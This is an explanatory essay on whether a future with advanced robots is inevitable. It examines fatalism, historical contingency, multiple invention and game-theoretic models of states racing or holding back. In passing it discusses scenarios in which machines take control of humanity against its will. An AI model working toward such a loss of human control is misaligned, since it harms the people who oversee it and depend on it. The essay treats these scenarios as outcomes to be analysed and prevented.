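# Whether humanity has one possible future with advanced robots or several

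## What does it mean to call a future with robots inevitable?

Since the 1980s, several roboticists and AI researchers have predicted that people will build machines cleverer than themselves and that these machines will end up in charge. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a fairly cheerful version in 1988. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, and Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, published much darker ones in the late 1990s. Others in the field think the future is open and depends on what people choose to design and permit. In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby (2000) accused all three writers of confusing what is possible with what is inevitable. In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, another part of the same paper, Whitby called a takeover (machines gaining control over humanity against its will) possible, but neither probable nor inevitable.

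People still disagree about whether a future with advanced robots is inevitable. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for the automation company Mechanize, argues that physics and economics have already fixed the rough course of civilization. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "inevitable" for several different claims.

In this debate, "robot" means any autonomous machine, with or without a body. An advanced robot is one that can do most of what a skilled person can, so a program running in a data center can count.

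### Four claims in one

Someone who believes there is only one future with robots usually believes four things:

- People will build advanced robots.
- The robots will replace people in most work and most decisions.
- People will lose control of the robots.
- The result will be a disaster.

Machines could outperform people without replacing them, replace them without taking control, and take control without causing a disaster. A country could own a machine that judges court cases better than any judge and still require a human judge. People could also keep control after being replaced, just as shareholders do none of a company's work but can still dismiss its managers. And if people did lose control, the machines might treat them well or be indifferent to them. Whether that would be a disaster depends partly on values, since some people would consider the loss of freedom itself a disaster,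 however well the machines treated them.

Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable, and they welcome it. Evidence that machines will take over most jobs would support their prediction as much as a pessimist's.

A later step on the list can happen without every earlier one. People could use perfectly obedient robots to destroy one another, for example, which would be a disaster with no loss of control. But anyone who argues that building robots will lead to replacement, then loss of control, then disaster has to multiply the probabilities of all four steps. If each step has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 41%, which is alarming but far from inevitable.

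### Possible, probable, inevitable

An outcome is possible if it has some real chance on at least one course people could take. It is probable if it is more likely than not on the course they are taking now. It is inevitable if it is almost certain on every feasible course. A feasible course is a set of actions that people and institutions could carry out, given their incentives and ability to coordinate. An outcome is contingent if its probability depends a good deal on what people do or on chance events.

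On these definitions, an outcome can be probable on one course, but it is inevitable only if every feasible course leads to it. Even showing that the present course will almost certainly end badly is therefore not enough to prove that a bad end is inevitable. That requires examining the alternatives too, and a single feasible course with a clearly different result would refute the claim.

### Fate and causes

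Two old philosophical ideas are easy to confuse with inevitability in this sense. One is fatalism, the idea that whatever will happen will happen no matter what anyone does. The classic argument for it comes from Aristotle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fatalism* discusses it in detail. Suppose that in 1900 one person predicts a sea battle on January 1, 2100, and another predicts that there will be none. One of them is right. If the prediction of a battle was already true in 1900, the argument goes, then something about the world in 1900 must have made it true, and nobody after 1900 could have prevented the battle. The same reasoning would apply to every event, including a robot takeover.

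Even if a prediction is true, it doesn't follow that nobody could prevent what it predicts. If someone said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National, the prediction was already true, but that doesn't mean the other horses had no chance. The 1973 race made the prediction true, and nothing in 1972 had to guarantee it. Similarly, there may already be a true answer to whether machines will rule in 2100, but it may depend partly on decisions people have not yet made.

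Ancient philosophers also discussed a practical version, the Idle Argument. According to this argument, you will either recover from your illness or not, and the result will be the same whether or not you see a doctor, so there is no point in seeing one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be going to recover *because* you see the doctor. Similarly, if a future with robots goes well, that may be because people did safety work. This reply doesn't prove that the work will succeed, just as seeing a doctor doesn't guarantee recovery.

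The other idea is causal determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* describes it as the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Determinists think that our choices have causes and also help cause what happens next, whereas fatalists think the takeover will come whatever we choose.

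The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that determinism does not make everything inevitable. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward 2006) critically examines his argument step by step. Dennett starts from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbors stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. This rule and the starting pattern fix the grid's whole future. Yet some patterns move around the grid, and hobbyists design patterns that dodge or destroy whatever would break them up. Dennett concludes that some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harm. He then reasons that whatever something avoids is avoidable, so not everything in a deterministic world is inevitable.

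Dennett argues that you can avoid a harm even if it was never going to happen. If you see a baseball coming and duck, it was never really going to hit you, but only because seeing it made you duck.

Steward's criticism is better. The harms in Dennett's argument did not happen, and nobody thought they were inevitable. To show that the *actual* events were not inevitable, Dennett has to show that something else could have happened, and he does this by considering worlds that start out slightly differently. But a deterministic world with exactly the same starting point has only one future. So there is still a valid impersonal sense in which things were bound to happen as they did.

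Steward seems right about this, but the remaining sense of "inevitable" is no use in an argument about robots. If determinism is true, whatever happens is inevitable in this sense, whether it is a robot takeover in 2060 or a worldwide ban on advanced robots in 2040. Since the word would apply equally to every event, calling a takeover inevitable would give no one a reason to stop working for a ban.

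### Inevitability as a matter of degree

In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed a more useful notion from the philosophy of history, that an outcome is contingent to the degree that it is sensitive to initial conditions and necessary to the degree that it is not. Everything may have causes in both cases, but small early changes would have led to something quite different if the outcome was contingent, while many starting points would have led to much the same result if it was close to necessary.

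Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, describes contingency and inevitability as bundles of timelines that either diverge or converge, using the outbreak of the First World War as an example. An assassin attacks Archduke Franz Ferdinand on June 28, 1914, and he dies in some of the histories that fit this description and lives in others. If most of the histories in which he lives contain no world war, the war was contingent. If most of them still lead to war, it was inevitable in the relevant sense. Determinism has no bearing on which of these is right. Real chance doesn't settle it either, since a casino would still make money over the year even if every spin of the roulette wheel were pure chance.

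How inevitable an event looks also depends on how we describe it, a connection Bakaiev (2019) draws for historical events in *The (Im)possible Ways of History*. "A large European war in the early twentieth century" could come about in many more ways than "a war that starts in summer 1914 after a murder". The same is true of predictions about robots. "Machines will do more of the work than they do now" is so broad that it is hard to see what would prevent it. "Machines will rule people by 2060" would come true only if many specific things happened. Evidence for the broad prediction doesn't carry over to the narrow one, though writers often switch between the two.

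Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on the date from which it is judged. Bouterse points out that on the contingent view, the science of 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because scientists had passed up many other paths by then. An outcome can therefore be contingent now and inevitable in twenty years, so people who say "we still have a choice" may completely agree with people who say "soon we won't."

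### Likely is not the same as unavoidable

In an example with invented numbers, outcome A has a 60% chance whatever anyone does. Outcome B has a 90% chance if states and companies race to build advanced robots, and a 10% chance if they agree to halt. At present they are racing.

On the present course, B has a 90% chance of happening and A has a 60% chance. Neither is inevitable, because 60% is well short of almost certain and B has a feasible alternative. A depends only on chance, so it makes sense to prepare for it and spend nothing on trying to prevent it. Prevention could reduce the risk of B from 90% to 10%.

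A forecaster who has to give one number for B will hide this. Let *q* be the chance that the halt happens. Then the overall chance of B is

0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*.

If the forecaster gives the halt a 5% chance, the forecast for B is 86%. B remains more likely than A until the chance of a halt reaches 37.5%. Even a correct gloomy forecast is therefore poor evidence of inevitability, because someone who sees only the 86% cannot tell whether nothing would help or whether one unlikely agreement would help enormously.

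Now suppose somebody shows that no government could ever check whether the others were keeping to the halt, and that no government would halt without such checks. The halt is then not feasible. B has a 90% chance on the only course left, so anyone who counts 90% as "almost certain" should now call B inevitable, even though only people's options have changed and the machines are the same.

### Feasible for whom?

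Much of the dispute is about that list. Suppose ten companies can build advanced robots, and any one of them carrying on is enough to keep the chance of B at 90%. One company stopping alone would change nothing, but all ten stopping would lower the chance to 10%. B is therefore unavoidable for each company but avoidable for the ten together. Barnett and colleagues take the single company's position when they write that the only real choice is to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. That may be true of their company, but it doesn't follow that it is true of ten companies under one law, or of the governments that could pass such a law. Whether those governments can act together needs a separate argument.

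A definition of "feasible" that is too narrow or too broad can settle the question in advance. If the word covers only what people will actually do, there is just one feasible course, and everything that happens on it is inevitable by definition. If it covers whatever is physically possible, nothing that people build is ever inevitable, because every engineer could quit.

Steward's account of the word "could" suggests a way between these. A driver who regrets turning right says "I could have turned left", and fairly ordinary facts make this true. The left turn was open, no sign forbade it, and nobody was threatening the driver, who had the ability and the opportunity to turn left but didn't use them. We can ask similar questions about a halt, such as whether governments can detect a hidden project, whether a government that signed would lose office for it, and what a company would lose by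 stopping and whether anyone could compensate it. The answers are uncertain, but they are matters of fact, and some of them change when people build new institutions or better ways of checking.

Audi (1986), reviewing van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will*, picks out a distinction that most writers on fatalism had missed. An event is *strongly* inevitable for you if it would happen no matter what you did. It is *weakly* inevitable if some action of yours would prevent it, but you would choose the wrong one if you tried, and nothing you do would tell you which is right. The lecture handout *Fatalism* (2023) applies this to Oedipus, who could have avoided killing Laius if he had known the facts. Some worries about advanced robots are about weak inevitability. A safe design may be well within engineers' powers, but they may have no way to find it in time. That course is open in principle, but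 it would be odd to call it feasible. Research can sometimes cure ignorance, but it could not prevent a strongly inevitable event.

Beliefs about what is feasible can also change what is feasible. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warns that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, "they probably will become so". For example, no government will bother to negotiate a halt that it expects every other government to refuse. This effect has limits, because believing that a halt is possible does not give governments a way to check that others are complying.

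### Many routes, one end

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can divert or delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. This comparison allows for many different histories. Software could take over office work before robots can clean a room, or the other way round. One country could get there first, or several could get there together. If all of these histories end with machines doing nearly all the work, they are different routes to the same end state, and listing more of them doesn't show that a different end state is possible.

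To show that humanity has several possible futures with advanced robots, one needs possible histories that lead to different lasting outcomes, for example one in which people can still overrule the machines and one in which they cannot. The same test applies to scenario planning, the practice of describing several plausible futures side by side, because four scenarios may be four ways of reaching the same outcome. How people get there also matters. A change that takes fifty years gives people time to retrain, pass laws and correct mistakes, while the same change in five years mostly does not. Slow and fast change may also lead to different outcomes, since what people manage to do along the way may decide the result.

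## Will advanced robots be built and used whatever anyone decides?

Comparing humanity to a stream doesn't prove that there is only one valley. Barnett and colleagues do give an argument, though, and it has five premises:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, so people can invent things only in certain orders.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, somebody soon invents the next one, and often several people do so independently.
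3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at much the same technologies.
4. People do not give up a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
5. Machines that fully replace workers offer such advantages.

They conclude that people will automate virtually every job.

To support the last premise, Barnett and colleagues compare giving a human cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up trash, with building a humanoid robot that does the whole job. Even with better equipment, each room still needs a person, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same is true of almost any job, so tools that assist people are only a stage on the way to machines that replace them. In their view, a country that refuses these machines will quickly fall far behind the others.

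Barnett and colleagues welcome this because they expect vast abundance and cures that let billions of people live much longer, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago finds the recruiting suspicious, because people who believe that something is inevitable shouldn't have to do anything to bring it about. His objection is wrong, because people can believe that something is inevitable and still want to make it happen sooner. Drago has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded a company that makes AI to help individual people compete.

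The cleaning example is better evidence about building robots than about using them. If a robot can clean a room alone, cheaply and well, hotels will probably buy it. But in some jobs the customer wants a person or the law requires one, so even robots that work perfectly may go unused.

Technologies depend on earlier ones, as telescopes depend on lens grinding. This dependence rules out some next steps but leaves many others open at any moment. Drago's example is that you don't need bigger arrows to build bigger shields. The argument therefore needs evidence that people end up taking the same next steps.

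### Inventing the same thing twice

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. Elisha Gray's lawyer filed an almost identical design the same day. Ten years later, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum.

Sociologists have collected cases like these for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In a passage that the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes, they note that at least six men claimed to have invented the electric railroad, and ask whether it was bound to come once railroads and electric motors existed.

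The sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make them independently. On this view, discoveries that only one person makes need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. The law professor Mark Lemley reports in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more teams independently invented almost all of them. Many of the exceptions were invented by accident.

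But a list of repeated inventions doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to count both kinds. In 1966 Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about their current research, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to it. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Hill and Stein found a rate of 2.9% for protein structures, where teams deposit results in a confidential database before publishing. For US patents the rate is only about 0.02%, even if every formal dispute over who was first counts as a real case of double invention.

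These numbers are surprisingly low after the story of Bell and Gray. Suppose you drop an idea, and the chance that somebody else will publish it is *p* in each later year. The chance that it is still missing after twenty years is then

(1 − *p*)²⁰.

If *p* is 2% to 3%, this comes to between 54% and 67%, so the idea would more likely than not still be missing. The calculation assumes that *p* stays constant, which Clancy admits may be wrong.

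It also treats all ideas alike, but important ones attract far more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If *p* is 10%, the chance that an idea is still missing after twenty years falls to 12%.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers only important inventions, about 190 from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of these, more than one person had described a workable version, seriously tried to build it, or succeeded. For 72, or 38%, more than one person succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

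The 38% is the more useful figure here because the larger one includes cases such as the transistor. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for one in 1926, but probably nobody could have built a working device with the materials of the time. But both figures may be too low as estimates of how often someone else would have made the invention if the first inventor hadn't. Once people know that something exists, they have little reason to invent it again, so we rarely find out who else would have invented it.

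People have seen the importance of advanced robots for decades, and many teams are trying to build them. This supports one claim by Barnett and colleagues, that if a single company gave up, another would probably build them.

### What repeated invention leaves open

People's decisions can change when a technology arrives, even if it is bound to arrive eventually. Bell Labs applied to patent its transistor in 1948, 22 years after Lilienfeld applied to patent his. For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that there was not enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 until about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. That gap is short, but the computing power itself depended on decisions by Nvidia's customers to buy its products. Drago lists other decisions that sped up AI development. Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping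 it secret might have been more profitable, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but even a few years would matter to people who need time to prepare.

It fixes only part of what people invent. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides could hardly read each other's journals. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, compared the titles of the two sides' papers and found that their topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended. Something similar happened in the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Iron Curtain fell, Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a great deal of work on such problems.

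Clancy concludes that the broad structure of knowledge is fairly robust but its details are not. In a longer argument, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, he suspects that the major kinds of technology will appear eventually, but that people can do a lot to change their timing, order and details. One reason people have this influence is that there are too many possible combinations of components to try them all. There are about 75 million ways to choose five components out of a hundred. The few combinations people try early attract more money and attention, so they develop further than the rest. Clancy also sees limits to this influence, because perhaps only a few combinations are useful, and people can find the same laws of nature by many routes.

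When more than one person invents the same thing, that is no evidence of how it will be used. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray designed nearly the same telephone, but nobody could have predicted from their designs who would own the telephone network or whether the police would be allowed to listen to calls.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support, but his *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) gives two conditions for a discovery to become "virtually inevitable". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Governments and investors strongly influence the second condition. Bell and Gray both wanted a telephone, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their case shows that the telephone didn't depend on Bell, but not that anyone would have invented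 it if every government had banned the work and no one had funded it.

### Societies that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigated fields, cities built on grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that problems often have only one efficient solution, and compare this with biology, where vertebrates and squid-like animals separately evolved camera-like eyes.

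They also include the wheel among the things that distant civilizations developed independently. This was a bad choice, and Drago makes good use of it. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built a straight paved road more than sixty miles long and had no carts to run on it. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also notes that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for almost two thousand years, and that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state and cooperated in other ways.

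A determinist can answer that the prediction just needed more time, since Mexico City is full of cars today. Drago says this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because a prediction without a date can never fail. He adds that a technology spreading from one society to another is different from both societies inventing it. Both points seem right, and they are enough to refute the claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. They are weaker objections to the prediction about robots. The Aztecs could do without carts partly because none of their neighbors had any, but a country that did without advanced robots today might have neighbors that used them.

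Another possible answer is that premodern societies don't count as evidence about modern technology. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas considers five ways of deciding which societies were technological enough to count, and finds a problem with each. If we pick those with monuments, road systems and armies, it is circular to conclude that all civilizations developed them. If we pick those that left great art, we favor people who built in stone. The Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar in the second century CE, but lightning burned them down. Picking the societies that treated their people best would exclude many inventive empires, and picking the survivors ignores the cases where a less advanced neighbor won.

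Maas proposes including all the cases, whether they show convergence or divergence, and then deciding how much weight each one deserves. The most obvious test for selecting cases, whether a society helped bring about the industrial revolution, is hard to apply because historians disagree about what caused it. The technology that mattered could be mining, if the cause was cheap coal, or the printing press, if it was the exchange of ideas.

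That seems the right procedure. Maas accepts that we can learn more from recent societies than from distant ones. Isolated societies deserve less weight here because they show only what people can do when no rival is watching, and the harder question is what people can do among several rivals.

### Advantages that nobody gives up

Much of the argument therefore rests on the premise about overwhelming advantages. Barnett and colleagues need it to explain why people have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They say that nuclear power had good substitutes, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an edge. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Their other examples are failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the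 designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

In all three of these failures, the people trying to stop the technology were not the people who wanted it. French manufacturers, for example, had no reason to share Britain's wish to keep the machines in Britain. In none of the three did the builders themselves fear what they were building. Nuclear weapons are closer to such a case, and attempts to limit them have had more mixed results than the essay suggests. Only nine states have these weapons, although many more could build them, and the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak.

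Drago points out that the essay's claim narrows, from technologies appearing almost by themselves when the conditions are right to only those with a decisive advantage being bound to appear. He says the narrower claim is also unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage wasn't decisive. This objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do set cloning aside for a reason that doesn't depend on the outcome, which is how long children take to grow up. But they offer no way to measure a new technology's advantage *before* knowing what happened to it, so their premise is hard to test and easy to defend against apparent counterexamples.

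Solar power is Drago's main counterexample. For a long time there was no good substitute for fossil fuels. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years while it was too expensive to compete. As companies built more of it, they learned to build it more cheaply, and now it can match fossil fuels on cost. So whether a technology is irreplaceable can depend on what people decide to pay for. Drago hopes early support can do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

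The comparison with solar power is weaker there. Solar panels and coal plants supply customers with the same electricity, but a worker with a good AI tool still sleeps and needs a salary, which was the point of the cleaning example. Drago admits that such tools may not stay competitive on every task forever, and says he can't guarantee that the approach will work. Solar power also spread because it became cheap, which supports the view that costs decide which technologies spread, though it shows that people can change those costs.

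The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has a different objection, which is that Barnett and colleagues assume humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now. He agrees that humanity coordinates poorly today, but he thinks the trend is toward more coordination, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines that make human labor worthless. Better coordination would make more courses feasible, but the trend is uncertain and, even if real, may be too slow to win the race.

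### Technology opens the door

Allan Dafoe offers the best explanation of why people might build something that most of them would rather not have. Dafoe wrote a thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology. Historians who reject determinism often say instead that technology gives people new options without forcing anyone to take them.

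When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. That group begins to win customers, land or wars, and the others have to adopt the technology too or gradually lose their resources to that group. After a while, almost everyone left is using the technology, including people who never wanted it. Dafoe's main case is Tokugawa Japan, which gave up firearms until American steamships arrived.

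Wars don't have to be frequent for this to happen, because people see the danger coming. Dafoe compares this foresight to aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash. Similarly, a government can work out that it would lose a war in twenty years and change course today.

Dafoe takes an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of energy systems. Britain at first had many small local power stations, which according to Hughes suited its idea of democracy because local people controlled them. They cost more than a national grid would have, and Britain accepted this until the Second World War, when the cost became too much and it moved toward one. People could choose the local system as long as they could afford its inefficiency.

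Dafoe also explains why scholars disagree about determinism. Those who study single decisions usually find people arguing and changing their minds, while those who study centuries find smooth trends, such as faster transport and taller buildings, that hardly seem to depend on anyone. He imagines scientists who study waves on the sea. Some show that wind makes waves, and others show that thrown rocks do. If somebody then claimed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, the wind and rock experts would be wrong to laugh, even if nobody yet knew how the Moon could do this. Dafoe sees competition as the hidden cause of the long-term trends, as gravity is of the tides.

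He applies this to AI as well. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. If they hadn't, somebody would probably have found those ideas once computing was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment. So there is a limited period in which a breakthrough is likely to come.

The mechanism is convincing, but it works only under certain conditions. The technology has to give a real advantage to whoever adopts it, and the winners have to be able to put pressure on everyone else. Some group also has to adopt it first, because until then the rest are under no pressure. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. He also doesn't think individuals are powerless, and he went to work at DeepMind partly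 because he believes a great deal depends on who is involved at pivotal moments.

### The view from close up

Social constructivists disagree with the determinists. They hold that people's interests, ideas and quarrels shape a technology at every stage. When they study a technology's history, they find dead ends, rival visions and inventors who didn't know what they were making. Nobody could have known in advance, for example, that the bicycle would look the way it does. They also find people making decisions, but no sign of the force that determinists call "technology".

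Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who look closely at the question generally agree that technologies are social products and that democracies can control them. Constructivists also worry that if everyone talks as though a machine with certain properties is bound to arrive, citizens will stop asking whether they want a different one. Some critics now raise the same worry about AI.

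Dafoe replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that giving people a naive picture of what they can change doesn't help them, because they may put their effort into something the whole system resists and achieve nothing. He also thinks the constructivists' methods were bound to miss competition. War is common over a thousand years of history, but a study of a single workshop will rarely show it. A constructivist could answer that competition is also something people do, and that "we have no choice, our rivals will do it" is an ideology like any other. Dafoe accepts that the evidence makes it hard to tell the two explanations apart, since people who have internalized a threat behave much like people who believe in an ideology.

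Each side seems right at its own scale, but for robots the small scale matters more than Dafoe's tide metaphor suggests. Whether the machines of the 2030s have a working off switch, or are owned by three companies or three million people, is a detail over a thousand years, but such details could decide whether the people alive at the time keep control. A theory that advanced robots will arrive can be correct without settling whether people keep control.

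The weakness in the constructivists' argument is that a parliament can forbid its own companies to build something but usually can't stop a rival state from building it. Competition may then force the parliament to allow it, depending on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### A game for two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to build advanced robots or hold back. The numbers are invented and show how good each result is for A and then for B:

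| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simple version of Dafoe's mechanism.

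Now suppose that the robots might cause a disaster that hits both states, whoever built them. Let *d* be the expected loss, meaning the probability of the disaster times the damage to each state. If a disaster would cost each state 50 points and has a 4% chance, *d* is 2. Subtract *d* from both states' results whenever anyone builds:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
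| **A builds** | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − *d*, 2 − *d* |

If B holds back, A now compares 3 with 4 − *d*, so holding back is better once *d* is greater than 1. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither state gains by breaking it alone. But if B builds, A still does better by building, since 2 − *d* is more than 1 − *d* however large *d* is. The race is therefore stable as well. The same two states with the same fears could end up in either situation, so neither competition nor danger alone determines whether they build.

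Which one they end up in depends largely on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *t*, then holding back is better for A when

*t* × *d* > 1.

If *d* is 2, A has to think B is more likely than not to hold back. If *d* is 10, the threshold is a 10% chance, and if *d* is 1.25, A needs to be more than 80% sure.

Verification therefore matters, because each government has better grounds for trusting the other if inspectors can find large hidden projects. Detection can also partly replace fear as a reason for restraint. Suppose A can spot B's project early and start its own before B gets any benefit. B can then expect at most 2, instead of the 4 that comes from building alone. Since 2 is less than 3, restraint is better for B even when *d* is zero. This fails if the first state to build gets a decisive lead before anyone notices, or if a project is small enough to hide.

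Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Suppose A's leaders put *d* at 10 and B's leaders put it at 0.5. B will build regardless of what A does. A's leaders know this and compare −9 for holding back with −8 for building, so they build too, even though they expect it to end badly. Even if they are right about the risk, they would have to convince B or make building less attractive to B in some other way.

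The table also assumes that both states would rather have no robots than have both build them. Barnett and colleagues would reject this. If automation brings the abundance and the cures they expect, each state might get 5 when both build, with hardly any *d* to subtract, and there would be no dilemma. Their prediction is therefore more likely to come true if more people in power share their view of the benefits, whether or not that view is right.

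Another assumption is that a second builder adds no danger. Suppose instead that each project brings its own risk, so that two projects lower everyone's payoff by 2*d*. When B builds, A now gets 2 − 2*d* by building and 1 − *d* by holding back. For any *d* above 1, holding back is better whatever B does, and the race is no longer stable. Whether a second project adds that much risk depends on the machines and can't be worked out from the game.

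Finally, there are more than two possible builders. Suppose there are ten states, each with a 95% chance of holding back, and one builder is enough to create the danger. Each state can be only 63% sure that the other nine will all hold back. If *d* is 1.5, it needs to be 67% sure, so it builds. With a single rival, it would be 95% sure and would hold back. Cheaper computing makes this worse. If Dafoe is right that any doctoral student can eventually afford the experiments, the states would have to restrain many people as well as each other.

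## Have societies taken different paths with the same technology?

Barnett and colleagues hold that people never give up a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute. One society that did so would refute them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a list of candidates called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It contains three that the researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated in detail and about a dozen, from airships to fracking, that nobody there has looked into yet. It is harder to find a case in which the technology met both conditions.

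### Guns in Japan

The most famous case of a society refusing a technology, Japan giving up guns, mostly didn't happen. In the version Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, so Japan lost the technology for about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to come back with more ships. A 15-year revolution followed, and Japan set about learning everything it could from the West.

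Most English-language writers got the first half of this story from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. Historians of Japan reject it. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their counts from local records. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. One group of mountain villages had 436 guns for 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. The peasants used their guns to shoot boars and deer. After a large uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

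Japan's rulers did restrict gunmaking. According to *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy that relies a good deal on Perrin, gunmakers had to move to one town in 1607 and get permission for each order. For most of the 18th century, the government ordered 35 large guns one year and 250 small ones the next, or only about 14,000 guns a century. The historians the post quotes disagree about the reason. Peter Lorge thinks peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth thinks the government deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. Some lords got around the rules. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then set up a hidden gun works.

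Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, the matchlock remained the main Japanese firearm for more than three centuries, while Western armies gradually replaced it. Japan gave up military strength, though no one has measured how much. This did the country little harm for about 250 years because there was hardly any war at home and no strong enemy at the coast. After Perry came, the domains hurried to improve their firearms, and the Nippon Foundation describes a rush to buy foreign ones.

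Dafoe's theory of competition still fits the corrected history fairly well, since outside pressure did end Japan's restraint. But the case is not proof that a society can forget a weapon.

### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the planet's environment to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the benefit to the world by mid-century at about a thousand times that, $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, but no country has tried it.

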